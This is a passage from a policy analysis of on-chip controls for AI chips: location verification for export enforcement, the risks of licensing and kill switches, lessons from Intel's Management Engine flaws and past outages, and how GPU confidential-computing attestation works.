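People who dealt with Nvidia in private give conflicting accounts of what it thought was possible. In Foster's unconfirmed account, the company said it could of course do the tracking, though he didn't ask why it wasn't doing so voluntarily. But former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that Nvidia told them in 2025 that locating chips would require entirely new technology and that the result would be easy to spoof, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarises the Semafor report.

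Both accounts may be accurate. Nvidia's representatives could have told Foster that they were able to locate a cooperative customer's chips, and told the staff that they could not build a check that no one could fool. But the claim that location verification would take entirely new technology is hard to reconcile with a tool Nvidia was demonstrating by the end of the same year. The Fund also quotes an Nvidia statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

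Cost is a weaker objection. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that pings were the cheapest way to meet the bill's requirements, according to Infobae's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. The magazine also considers pings harder to evade than facility inspections or sworn statements.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had reached a similar view two years earlier. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, less than the price of one of Nvidia's flagship systems. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects the bill to require ten more full-time staff at the Commerce Department, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. These figures leave out what companies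 would spend on audits of air-gapped sites and on explaining false alarms, which would depend mostly on how strictly regulators treated chips that did not respond.

### What happens after an alert

A location check only detects diversion. The exporter would have to report it to the Commerce Department, which could investigate the buyer, block further sales and help prosecutors. None of this would affect the chips that had already reached China, which could go on training models for years.

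The alert may also come late. The institute's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they aren't plugged in. By the time a chip is overdue to respond, the shell company that bought it may be gone. The institute suggests using pings as a first line of detection, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. This would suit the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which Transformer describes as extremely short of resources. With a list of chips that have stopped responding and their last confirmed locations, its inspectors would at least know where to start.

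The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, shows how such a list could help and where it would fall short. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the US over suspected smuggling to China and denies wrongdoing. Huang said that Nvidia had studied the company's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg later reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia had disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. Signed replies from the chips could have settled much of that argument, but only if Megaspeed had allowed the chips to send them.

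Location checks would not have cut off Megaspeed's supply. Nvidia says it ended all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025. Yet Malaysian trade records examined by Bloomberg show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, that November. By then Nvidia already had enough doubts about Megaspeed to stop dealing with it, but did not control the other routes by which the chips could arrive.

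Mistakes do much less harm when a location check has no power to disable chips. Hoefer warns that companies would have to deal with false positives, and they surely would, since cables break and internet traffic sometimes takes strange routes. A false alarm at a hospital's data centre would lead to a phone call and perhaps a visit from an inspector, while the hospital's computers kept running.

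## Whether one compromise could disable a large share of AI chips

The worst outcome critics describe is a single event that stops AI chips at many companies at once. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers who exploited licensing or similar controls could "render all U.S. manufactured semiconductors useless". That is an exaggeration, because most American semiconductors would never contain the control. In a more plausible but still alarming scenario, a stolen key, an employee's misuse of one or an engineer's mistake disables most of one maker's chips in data centres around the world within hours or days.

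### How much depends on one vendor

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Epoch AI also estimates that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, so a flaw common to all of Nvidia's chips could affect the equivalent of roughly 10 million. These figures are approximate because public data on AI hardware is patchy. They come from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains.

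Google and Amazon design their own chips, so a thief who stole Nvidia's signing key could not use it against those chips. A licensing authority that used one key to license every maker's chips could remove that separation, and its failure would then affect more computers than a failure at Nvidia could.

Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. One advantage is that companies of that size can test an update on a few machines before they install it on the rest, but only if they control the timing.

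### Three attacks and two mistakes

Nobody has yet disabled AI chips in this way, but similar things have happened to other devices. The cases below include attacks on satellite modems, home routers and a medical company's computers, and mistakes by a security company and a maker of virtual-reality headsets.

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder knocked out tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the intruder entered through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the network used to manage the modems, and sent legitimate management commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Many dropped off the network in about 45 minutes, and operators lost remote control of 5,800 German wind turbines. A factory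 reset could repair a modem, but replacing it was often quicker, and within five weeks Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones.

The attack on home routers did more lasting damage. Between 25 and 27 October 2023, hundreds of thousands of routers belonging to one US internet provider stopped working for good, according to *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024), an investigation by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen. Early reports, such as TechSpot's, put the number above 600,000. Black Lotus Labs has since become more cautious about the total, because the provider may have taken some of the missing routers offline itself to limit the damage. About 179,000 internet addresses that had shown a router of the main affected brand vanished from the lab's scans. The attackers probably corrupted the firmware, so customers had to wait for new hardware. Black Lotus Labs never recovered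 the destructive code or found out how the attackers got in, but it is highly confident that the attack was deliberate.

The closest match to a kill switch is a more recent attack on Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment. On 11 March 2026, intruders wiped computers and phones at the company. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the intruders appeared to have used the remote-wipe command in Microsoft Intune, which IT departments use to manage staff devices. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) give no count of the devices. SOCRadar, a security firm, cites public reports of about 80,000, while MassDevice reports that the attackers claimed more than 200,000. Cybersecurity Dive identifies the attackers as Handala, an Iran-backed group. Stryker's medical products kept working, but shipping delays forced some patients to reschedule operations. On 9 April, about four weeks after the attack,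 the company told investors that its factories, ordering and distribution were fully restored.

Nvidia's Reber accepts remote wiping as a feature that users choose and control. At Stryker, intruders turned such a feature against the company that had chosen it. The damage stayed within Stryker because its administrators had no power over anyone else's devices. A national kill switch would not be confined to one company's devices unless its designers built in that limit.

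The largest of these incidents, the CrowdStrike crash of 19 July 2024, was a mistake. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of Windows, and loads early in start-up. That day, the company sent customers a file of new detection rules. One rule made the software check the 21st value in a list of only 20, so the software read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that testing missed the mismatch partly because all the earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position.

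The file was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online after five days and about 99% after ten, with the remaining gap within the normal weekly variation. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

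The other mistake was much smaller, but it is the best precedent for how licensing could fail. Software companies sign their files using certificates that expire. On 7 March 2018, a certificate for the Oculus Rift, a virtual-reality headset, expired before anyone had replaced it, and every Rift stopped working. Sophos News' *Rift keels over after Oculus forgets to renew security certificate* (2018) reports that the expired certificate also blocked the company's usual way of sending updates, which complicated the repair. The headsets worked again by around midnight, and owners got $15 in store credit, according to PC Gamer's *Oculus has fixed the Rift outage that affected all users (Updated)* (2018).

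All three attacks stayed within a single company's network or services, while both mistakes spread to a vendor's customers everywhere. So these cases are better evidence that a vendor's error could stop chips at many companies than that an attacker could. They also suggest that anyone drafting a mandate should worry at least as much about careless administration as about foreign hackers. A signature check would not have stopped CrowdStrike's file, because the file really did come from CrowdStrike.

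### How many chips would stop

A broadcast kill command is the most dangerous design, because whoever can issue it can stop every chip connected to the command channel at once. Recovery could be quick if the command only paused the chips, but if it corrupted their firmware, as the attackers seem to have done with the routers, someone might have to replace the hardware.

Licensing would fail more slowly. Suppose each licence lasts *L* days and owners always renew *R* days before the old one runs out. If renewal dates fall evenly across the calendar, the chips have between *R* and *R* + *L* days left at any moment, in equal proportions. An attacker who blocks all new licences for *T* days stops the chips that had less than *T* days left. As a fraction of all licensed chips, that is

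max(0, (*T* − *R*)/*L*), up to a maximum of 1.

With 30-day licences and no early renewal, a three-day block on renewals would stop 3/30, or 10%, of the chips. With seven-day licences, it would stop 3/7, or 43%. If owners renewed seven days early, it would stop none.

| Licence length and early renewal | 3-day block | 14-day block | 30-day block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, none | 10% | 47% | 100% |
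| 7 days, none | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days, 7 days early | 0% | 23% | 77% |
| 7 days, 7 days early | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Petrie recommends licences that last long enough (days, for example) for the licensor to restore communication some other way. In an emergency, the licensor could send licences by satellite or have someone carry them on a storage device. On these figures, a licence of a few days would be too short unless owners renewed early.

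The calculation leaves out several things that could make an outage worse, such as licences that all expire together. If a licensor issued all its licences on the first of the month, a three-day block would stop either no chips or all of them, depending on the date. Rift headsets all stopped working at once because they relied on the same certificate.

Losing 10% of the chips could also stop much more than 10% of the work, because AI servers often contain eight GPUs that work together. If each chip had its own renewal date, only about 43% of these servers (0.9^8) would keep all eight running. Licensors could avoid this by renewing all the chips in a server together and spreading the dates across servers.

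Restarts are a more serious problem. In Petrie's designs, a power cut erases the unused allowance, so even a chip with three weeks left could not resume work while licences were blocked. An attacker who could both block licences and force servers to restart, perhaps with a faulty driver, would not have to wait for allowances to run out. A stock of spare numbered licences would protect the owners.

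Someone who steals the licensing key can use it only to keep chips running. Destroying every copy of the key would be much worse, because no one could issue another licence. With 30-day licences and no early renewal, every chip would stop within a month. Petrie acknowledges that the chips would then be permanently disabled, so he recommends encrypted backups in several places and strict physical security.

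If the licensing key were lost, recovery would depend on where the chip stores the matching public key. In Petrie's firmware design, the public key is part of the firmware, so the chipmaker could sign an update containing a new one. In his main hardware design, the public key is fixed in the circuit, so the loss would make the chips permanently unusable unless they also contained blocks that accepted another key.

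A location check has no shutdown command to steal and no licence to block, which makes a mass shutdown much less likely but still possible. CrowdStrike's software had no feature for disabling computers either, but it crashed them because it ran in the kernel and misread a file. If a location check runs in the chip's firmware, a badly tested update could crash chips in a similar way.

### The keys that vendors already hold

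Supporters of on-chip controls can reply that most of this danger already exists. Anyone with Nvidia's signing key could sign firmware designed to start and then stop working, and an H100 would accept it.

Petrie's firmware proposal depends on the chipmaker being able to update chips it has already sold so that they halt without a licence. A thief with the chipmaker's signing key could do the same and never issue a licence. Petrie warns that attackers might steal the key or persuade an employee to create a modified version of the firmware.

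Rollback protection could make such an attack harder to undo, because malicious firmware could raise the minimum version number and prevent the owner from reinstalling a version that worked. The vendor would then have to sign a newer version and get it onto chips that might no longer start properly.

This reply shows that customers already trust Nvidia with a key that could do enormous damage. A kill switch could still add significant risk, because it has to work without the operator's approval. For now, someone usually has to install new firmware, and a cloud company that sees an update fail on 100 machines will not install it on the next 100,000.

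A mandate would also add a second organisation that attackers could target. Petrie thinks chipmakers should not decide who gets licences because they would have a conflict of interest, so a regulator would hold its own key. If the vendor and the regulator each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of a key in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did would be almost 2%. This nearly doubles the risk for a kill switch, but it matters less for licensing.

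Critics also argue that a mandate would give attackers a tested way to shut chips down. A thief who stole Nvidia's signing key would still have to write malicious firmware that worked on each model of chip and then get it installed. With a kill switch, the vendor would already have done most of that work. Viasat's attacker used existing management commands, and Viasat found no evidence that anyone had compromised its firmware-update process. Stryker's attackers apparently misused a remote-wipe feature in much the same way.

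How much a mandate would add to the motive for an attack is less clear. A state preparing for war with the US would already want Nvidia's signing key. But licensing might attract criminals who have no use for that key. A gang that blocked a licensor's servers could demand a ransom before the licences ran out, and each day more customers would press the licensor to pay.

The supporters' reply is fairly convincing for a system of long-lasting licenses, because a copied key can't stop chips and an outage takes time to do harm. It is weak for a broadcast kill switch, which removes the operator's chance to refuse a bad update and gives an attacker a ready-made way to disable chips.

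### What safer designs give up

A regulator refusing to issue a licence has the same effect on a chip as a hacker blocking it, because in both cases no licence arrives. The formula therefore also shows how quickly a regulator could stop chips on purpose. With 30-day licences and no early renewal, a regulator that stopped issuing licences in an emergency would have stopped only 10% of chips after three days. If owners renewed seven days early, it could not stop any in the first week. Any reserve of licence time that keeps honest owners' chips running through an outage delays a deliberate pause by the same amount.

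This delay matters much less for smuggling. With 90-day licences renewed 30 days early, a smuggled chip might run for 120 days after the regulator stopped renewing its licence, which is less than 7% of a five-year working life. A regulator could therefore allow long licences and large reserves if it only wanted to make smuggled chips a bad investment, but not if it wanted to halt a dangerous training run within days.

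| Design choice | How it limits an accident or attack | What the regulator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day licences instead of 30-day | A 3-day block with no early renewal stops 3% of chips instead of 10% | A refusal can take 60 days longer to stop a chip |
| Renewal 30 days early | Blocks of up to 30 days stop no chips | Every refusal takes effect 30 days later |
| Expired chips keep half their speed | The same outage costs half as much computing | Two unlicensed chips can replace one licensed chip |
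| Separate keys for ten regions or batches | Losing one key affects about a tenth of the chips | Thieves have ten keys to try for, and each would unlock a tenth of the chips |
| Exemptions for critical uses | Exempt users keep working | Smugglers can pose as exempt users or buy their chips |
| Staged shutdown commands that need a second approval | One person cannot stop every chip at once | An emergency shutdown takes longer |

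Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches of chips. They help only if the licensor stores them separately, since a thief who breaks into a shared vault can take them all. Regional keys would also make it easier to cut off one region deliberately, so an allied government might want to hold its own key.

Requiring a second approval is comparatively easy. A week after the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026) advised companies to require another administrator's consent before anyone could wipe devices. A kill switch could use the same rule, and could also stop a few hundred chips before the rest. Neither precaution would help if attackers controlled the system that counts the approvals, or if the people giving them were too rushed to check.

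Exemptions are harder to arrange. A hospital that rents computing power from a cloud company has no chips of its own to exempt, so the cloud company would have to set machines aside for it. Regulators could instead exempt the five largest owners, which would protect 71% of the world's AI computing capacity from a licensing failure. All five are American companies, so the US government can investigate them or take them to court without a control on their chips. But licensing could then not slow the training of advanced models in their data centres, which is one of the main goals of some of its supporters.

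## Whether privileged subsystems make computers less safe: the case of Intel's Management Engine

Most PCs with an Intel processor already contain a privileged subsystem that their owners have no official way to remove. Since 2008, most Intel chipsets have included the Management Engine, a small separate processor that runs only firmware signed by Intel. Outside researchers have spent years looking for flaws in it, and Intel has published advisories on what they found. This record is a good test of the claim that a mandated control would make AI chips less secure, although AI chips differ from PCs in ways that affect the answer.

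### A second computer inside the PC

Intel's Management Engine sits inside the chipset, which carries almost all the traffic between the main processor and other devices. The engine can therefore reach nearly all the data on the computer, according to *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* from Positive Technologies, a security company whose researchers worked out much of how the engine functions. The version Intel introduced in 2015 has its own operating system, a modified form of MINIX with a memory manager and a file system. It keeps working when the main processor is off, the same researchers note in Black Hat's *How To Hack A Turned Off Computer*.

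The Management Engine starts the main processor and manages power, and recent PCs cannot start without valid engine firmware. Hobbyists who removed most of that firmware found that a PC might start normally and then shut down after about 30 minutes. An AI chip that requires a licence would be designed to do something similar when the licence expired.

The engine also helps secure the PC by checking its start-up firmware for unauthorised changes and protecting keys for disk encryption. Nearly all Intel PCs have had one since 2008, which leaves little to compare them with. Both facts make it hard to tell whether PCs would be safer without it.

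Active Management Technology (AMT) is a remote-administration feature that runs on the engine in many business PCs. It lets IT staff in another building switch a PC on or off, see its screen, control its keyboard and install a new operating system. AMT has its own networking software, so it works even when Windows will not start. Remote repair saves many trips for a company with thousands of PCs in dozens of offices.

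The Management Engine once had a feature much like the controls now proposed for AI chips. EFF listed among the engine's modules a system for tracking stolen laptops and wiping them remotely. The 34C3 slides *Intel ME myths and reality* date the removal of this anti-theft feature to 2014. The feature served the laptop's owner, so it is a poor precedent for a control that the owner cannot refuse, but it does show that a chipmaker can build tracking and remote wiping into a privileged subsystem.

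### What researchers and attackers found

The table sets out three groups of flaws and one case of misuse.

| Case | Access needed | Machines affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMT login flaw, May 2017 | A network connection to a PC with AMT set up, or an ordinary account on the PC | Business PCs with 1st- to 7th-generation Core processors | New firmware for every affected generation |
| Engine flaws, November 2017 | Local or physical access; one flaw worked over a network but required administrator rights | PCs and servers with 1st- to 8th-generation Core, several Xeon and some Atom, Pentium and Celeron processors | New firmware, except for engine versions 6 and 7 |
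| Start-up code flaw, May 2019 | Generally physical access, special equipment and a lot of expertise | Most Intel chipsets of the previous five years | Firmware that blocks known attacks; corrected hardware in newer chips |
| PLATINUM's use of AMT, June 2017 | Administrator rights and an AMT password | A handful of computers in Southeast Asia | No flaw to fix, but security software can detect the misuse |

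The first flaw, CVE-2017-5689, was the most dangerous to ordinary companies because an attacker could get past AMT's password check from elsewhere on the network. Intel (2017) rated it critical and credited its discovery to Maksim Malyutin of the security firm Embedi. EFF explained that an attacker would gain the powers of the company's own IT team. The network attack worked only if someone had set up AMT, and PCs usually do not come with it set up. The flaw did not affect consumer PCs with consumer firmware or servers running Intel's server firmware.

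The flaw had gone unnoticed for about seven years, according to Techdirt's *Recent Intel Chipsets Have A Built-In Hidden Computer*. The oldest affected firmware, version 6.0, came out in 2009, which fits that estimate. Intel wrote corrected firmware for all the affected generations, but PC owners normally had to get it from their computers' manufacturers. Intel's advisory links to about a dozen manufacturers, each with its own schedule.

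NIST's *CVE-2017-5689 Detail* records that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in January 2022, almost five years after Intel released the fix. The entry gives no number of victims, so it shows that attackers exploited the flaw but not how widely.

The flaws of late 2017 went deeper into the engine. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies found a way to run unsigned code on it in chipsets for Intel's 2015 Skylake processors and their successors. Malware running on the engine would be invisible to most security software and could survive reinstalling Windows and updating the PC's start-up firmware.

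Intel carried out a thorough review in response to external researchers' reports and found several vulnerabilities. Intel (2017) warned that an attacker could crash the system, run hidden code, or impersonate the engine and so undermine its attestations. Location checks on AI chips rely on attestation, so an owner who could impersonate the security processor could make a false location report look genuine.

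Intel's response also shows how a long-lived product can remain in use after its support ends. In May 2017, the company fixed the AMT login flaw in engine versions 6 and 7, which belong to the first two generations of Core processors. In November, it planned no fix for those versions because it no longer supported them.

Nobody can completely repair the third flaw, CVE-2019-0090, in chips already sold. A memory protection switches on slightly too late when the engine starts. The code responsible is in read-only memory, and Intel (2020) explains that the affected chipsets have no mechanism for patching it. The company therefore used firmware updates to block the known ways to exploit the flaw, and corrected the hardware in newer chips. SecurityWeek reports that Intel first learned of the problem from a partner and that Positive Technologies later found it independently.

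Ermolov warned in Engadget's *Researchers discover that Intel chips have an unfixable security flaw* (2020) that Intel used a single key for an entire generation of chipsets and that "utter chaos will reign" once someone extracted it. But according to Intel, each machine has its own identifying keys, which are encrypted with a hardware key common to the chipset family. Someone who extracted the common key would still need to get the encrypted keys out of each chip. AI chips should also have separate keys, so that breaking into one does not reveal the secrets of all the others.

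According to Intel's paper, the flaw could compromise the secure clock and counter that the engine provided to some PC software. An offline licence needs functions like these to expire. Intel's firmware updates also depend on rollback protection, as Petrie's firmware licence does. Of the eight chipset families that Intel lists, four had no hardware rollback protection, and in three of the others the PC maker had to enable it during manufacturing. A regulator would therefore have to verify that every chip supported the protection and had it switched on.

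Positive Technologies later reported that Ermolov had found a new way to exploit this flaw and several others that Intel had already fixed. On some Pentium, Celeron and Atom processors, flaws that had allowed only a partial compromise could now lead to a complete one. Early assessments can therefore understate how serious a flaw in a privileged subsystem is.

### An attack that used no flaw

PLATINUM, a well-resourced hacking group that targeted organisations in South and Southeast Asia, used a tool that moved files through an AMT feature designed to let administrators communicate with a PC over the network. This traffic bypassed Windows, so firewalls and monitoring programs on the PC could not detect it. Microsoft discovered the tool and, after analysing it with Intel, confirmed that it did not exploit any vulnerability in AMT.

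The group must already have had administrator rights on the computers. Microsoft did not know whether the group had activated AMT itself or used an existing installation. In either case, AMT made the intrusion harder to detect, but the intruders did not get in through it. Microsoft believed this was the first malware to misuse the chipset in this way, and said that its security software could distinguish the misuse from legitimate administration.

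This case supports part of Reber's argument. Even a perfectly programmed privileged function can help an intruder, because it operates where the owner's other defences cannot detect it. This concern applies to a control that can send data out of an AI chip, but much less to a licence check that can only accept or reject a file.

### The record up to 2026

Intel is still fixing flaws in the engine, which it now calls the Converged Security and Management Engine. In August 2025, Intel (2025) announced updates for the engine, its server counterpart and AMT. The flaws could let attackers gain extra privileges or obtain information, and Intel rated the advisory high in severity.

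In February 2026, Intel (2026) fixed more flaws that could disclose information or cause a denial of service, which makes a system unavailable. An attacker could exploit one of them with only a network connection and no account, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). It could seriously disrupt AMT, but GCVE rated its effect on the availability of other systems as low.

On 11 August 2026, Intel published two further advisories. One, rated high severity, covered flaws in AMT that could cause a denial of service or disclose information (Intel, 2026). The other, rated medium, covered a flaw in the engine and its server counterpart that could give an attacker greater privileges (Intel, 2026). Intel released firmware updates for both.

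After eighteen years of development, Intel's Management Engine still has serious bugs. The number of advisories is a poor measure of danger, however, because a company that looks harder for flaws will publish more advisories. A product this complex would be more worrying if it had none.

### The demand for an off switch

Critics had objected to the engine well before the flaws of 2017. Joanna Rutkowska, who founded the security company Invisible Things Lab, published *Intel x86 considered harmful* (2015) that October. Two months later, at a hacker conference in Hamburg, she restated why she considered Intel's processors "insecure and untrustworthy" and proposed ways to build a more trustworthy laptop, The Register (2015) reported.

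Her team had studied the engine since 2008 and had demonstrated malware that ran on it. In *Intel x86 considered harmful (new paper)*, her announcement of the paper, she recalled believing that the main operating system could protect itself with VT-d, an Intel feature that restricts which parts of memory other components can reach. A book by an Intel architect left her depressed about the engine, and she began looking for ways around it. Intel maintained in 2020 that a properly configured VT-d stops a compromised engine from reading the main system's memory without permission. If so, a privileged subsystem need not have unlimited power over the rest of the machine, provided such protections are set up correctly.

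EFF responded to the AMT flaw in May 2017 by calling on Intel to document the engine's modules, let customers audit the code and provide a supported way to turn the engine off. Where other security features needed the engine, EFF wanted a version that did little besides support them. It feared that without these changes, Intel processors might be unsuitable for many kinds of critical infrastructure. Techdirt reported that Google, a large Intel customer, wanted to remove the engine from all its servers.

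In August 2017, Positive Technologies described an undocumented setting that partly switches off the Management Engine. Its name referred to the High Assurance Platform, a trusted-computing programme linked to the US National Security Agency. When the setting is on, the engine starts the PC and then stops before launching its main functions. Intel told the researchers that it had made the change at the request of equipment manufacturers, whose customer was evaluating the government programme. Intel also said that it had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it.

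The "kill switch" in The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) let a computer's operator turn off the vendor's subsystem, which is almost the opposite of what the term means in the debate over AI chips.

The setting removes much of the risk but not all of it, because several low-level modules still run. Timothy Pearson of Raptor Engineering complained that people were calling the engine disabled when it was only limited. In a 2017 mailing-list post, *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, he called the remaining parts "still hackable". The later start-up flaw partly supports him, since it was in code that runs before the setting takes effect.

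A US government programme wanted to switch off a privileged subsystem in its own computers, which is awkward for supporters of mandatory controls. An AI chip could meet most of EFF's other demands, including documentation, audits and minimal firmware. But letting owners switch off the subsystem would defeat a licence check, as would Schoen's owner override. A mandatory check would therefore deny buyers the only remedy that works before anyone has found a flaw.

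### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Nvidia's data-centre chips already contain privileged processors of their own. A team from IBM Research and Ohio State University investigated those in the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe three that matter for security:

- The **Foundation Security Processor** starts early and checks Nvidia's signatures on other firmware before that firmware can run.
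- The **GPU System Processor** initialises the chip, manages its resources and negotiates encryption keys with the host computer.
- The **Secure Processor**, known as SEC2, appears to produce the chip's attestation reports. Only it can read the secret identity key that the factory puts into the chip.

Their firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer much of this from patents and from the messages that pass between the chip and Nvidia's software. The evidence conflicted, with an Nvidia talk assigning attestation to the Foundation Security Processor and the company's patents assigning it to SEC2. EFF complained about much the same lack of openness at Intel in 2017.

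Supporters of on-chip controls can reasonably say that a licence check would not introduce a new kind of component, because the H100 already has processors that its owner cannot reprogram and the check could run on one of them. It would therefore add less risk than the creation of the Management Engine did, but it would still add some. When Nvidia added confidential computing, it layered new protections over older components to keep existing software working. Gu and colleagues conclude that this made the system more complex and gave attackers more places to probe.

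Another concern is how long Intel's flaws went undetected. If a chip is used for five years and a flaw takes seven to find, the chip could be vulnerable for its whole working life without its owner knowing. Once found, flaws in AI chips would be easier to patch. Intel's fixes had to go through about a dozen PC makers and then reach a great many offices, whereas five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity and have staff to install updates.

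A licence checker would also be much simpler than the engine, and less code generally means fewer mistakes and an easier audit. The engine includes networking software and a Java machine for running small programs. Even after hobbyists removed everything they could from the 2015 version, about 650 kilobytes of firmware remained. The signature-checking circuit in Petrie's hardware design needs only about 9,000 logic gates. The comparison is rough because one is software and the other a circuit, and a complete licence checker also needs a meter and secure storage.

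The lack of a network connection may matter even more. All the flaws described here that were exploitable over a network were in AMT or the related manageability features, while exploiting flaws elsewhere in the engine generally required local or physical access. This suggests that the proposed controls carry quite different risks. A kill switch resembles AMT because it is designed to receive outside commands. An offline licence check resembles the engine without AMT because an attacker must first get a file or program onto the machine. A location check falls between the two because its messages cross a network, but ordinary software on the host computer can handle the connection.

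However, requiring local access offers less protection in a cloud data centre than in an office. A cloud company may assign a whole GPU to a customer's virtual machine, which, in the arrangement Gu and colleagues studied, has the privileges needed to configure the chip. The customer can therefore send requests to some of the GPU's privileged processors without breaking into anything. If a flaw in the control let that customer make lasting changes, the next customer could receive a disabled or compromised chip.

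None of the accounts by Intel, Microsoft and the engine's critics describes a mass attack through the engine. PLATINUM's tool reached a handful of computers, and CISA's listing shows only that somebody had exploited the AMT flaw. Most of these accounts date from 2015 to 2020, so they cannot rule out a larger attack since then. They are weak evidence about espionage, because malware in the engine would be difficult to notice, and somewhat better evidence about sabotage, because an attack that disabled thousands of PCs would have been hard to miss.

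On this evidence, a privileged subsystem that listens to the network makes computers less safe, at least for companies that turn it on. AMT's users accept that risk because AMT saves them work. The evidence against a small, offline licence checker is weaker, and mostly concerns what an attacker could do after gaining access to the machine. But such a checker gives the machine's owner little in return for the risk, so the quality of its code and the ability to inspect it matter a great deal.

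### Open designs as an answer to closed code

Secrecy slowed the study of the engine. Intel compressed much of the 2015 version's code in a format outsiders could not read, so Positive Technologies had to reconstruct the compression method before it could analyse the code. By the end of 2017, its researchers could run their own code on the engine. Attackers with enough money could have done the same work in secret.

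Proponents of on-chip controls therefore want the most sensitive parts to be open source. Two projects already publish designs for a root of trust. OpenTitan, backed by Google, is a design for a separate security chip, and Caliptra, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a design for a block inside a larger processor. Such a block could check firmware signatures and support attestation, and independent researchers could look for mistakes in the published design before manufacturing made them permanent.

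Much work remains between publishing a design and securing the world's AI chips with it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some on-chip security features are already common because they protect customers. But they list thoroughly vetted, open-source hardware for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing as something engineers still have to develop, and getting it into leading AI chips as a separate task. Nvidia's involvement in Caliptra has not made the H100's security firmware open.

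Open code would have helped with some of Intel's problems more than others. More people could have examined the AMT password check, and they might have found the mistake in less than seven years. Publishing the code would not have let anyone rewrite the read-only memory in chips already sold, or stopped PLATINUM from using a feature that worked as designed. Buyers would also need a way to check whether their chips matched the published design.

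Baker and colleagues think countries might have to replace insecure AI chips before they could rely on features inside the chips. One of their alternatives is to put the monitoring in a separate device, as in the FlexHEG proposal. Engineers could add some versions of this device to existing hardware. If a device had an unfixable flaw like Intel's, its owner could replace it and keep the chips.

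## Whether on-chip controls can hold against the chip's owner

An on-chip control has to enforce a rule against the chip's owner, whereas computer security normally protects the owner from outsiders. The owner has physical access to the chip, can work on it for years and may have a state's budget. O'Gara and colleagues think such controls might be most valuable where legal remedies are unreliable. Owners there may also have the most to gain by breaking the controls, since secretly escaping a limit on AI could bring a large economic or military advantage.

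The usual defences depend on the owner's cooperation. A bank locks its server room, watches for intruders and installs security updates, but a chip owner who wants to defeat an on-chip control will do none of this.

Ansari divides likely attackers into three tiers. A company that only wants to avoid licence fees will mostly look for software mistakes, which signed firmware and proper start-up checks can largely prevent. Better-funded groups in permissive countries could also buy equipment that measures a chip's power use or disturbs its voltage. A state with a semiconductor laboratory could open the chip and alter its circuits.

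### How confidential computing works

Nobody has shown a licence check on an AI chip in public, so researchers cannot yet attack one. The best evidence comes from existing products designed to keep secrets from whoever runs the machine.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's administrator. A hospital could use one to process patient records on a rented server without letting the cloud company read them. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on part of a physical one. The processor encrypts whatever it sends to memory, using a key the cloud company does not have.

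GPU confidential computing extends this protection to a graphics processor and its link to the host computer. Nvidia introduced it with the H100 generation, and it works only alongside a TEE on the main processor. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that it slowed language models on an H100 by 4–8%. Computing directly on encrypted data, the main cryptographic alternative, can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing.

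Gu and colleagues reconstructed how an H100 establishes that it is trustworthy:

1. As the chip starts, its security processors check Nvidia's signatures on the firmware.
2. The chip measures its firmware and settings by calculating a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. It combines some of these measurements with a built-in secret to produce a key for signing reports.
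3. A firewall shuts the host computer out of the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. Before it came on, 7.94% of the register locations that Gu and colleagues scanned returned a value. Afterwards only 0.02% did, or 1,042 locations, and they want Nvidia to explain what those are for.
4. The customer's virtual machine requests an attestation report, which has room for 64 measurements. It traces the signature back to Nvidia through a chain of certificates, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values.
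5. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work.

Under an on-chip control, a regulator would take the customer's place in step 4. A valid report would show that the chip was running firmware with an intact licence check.

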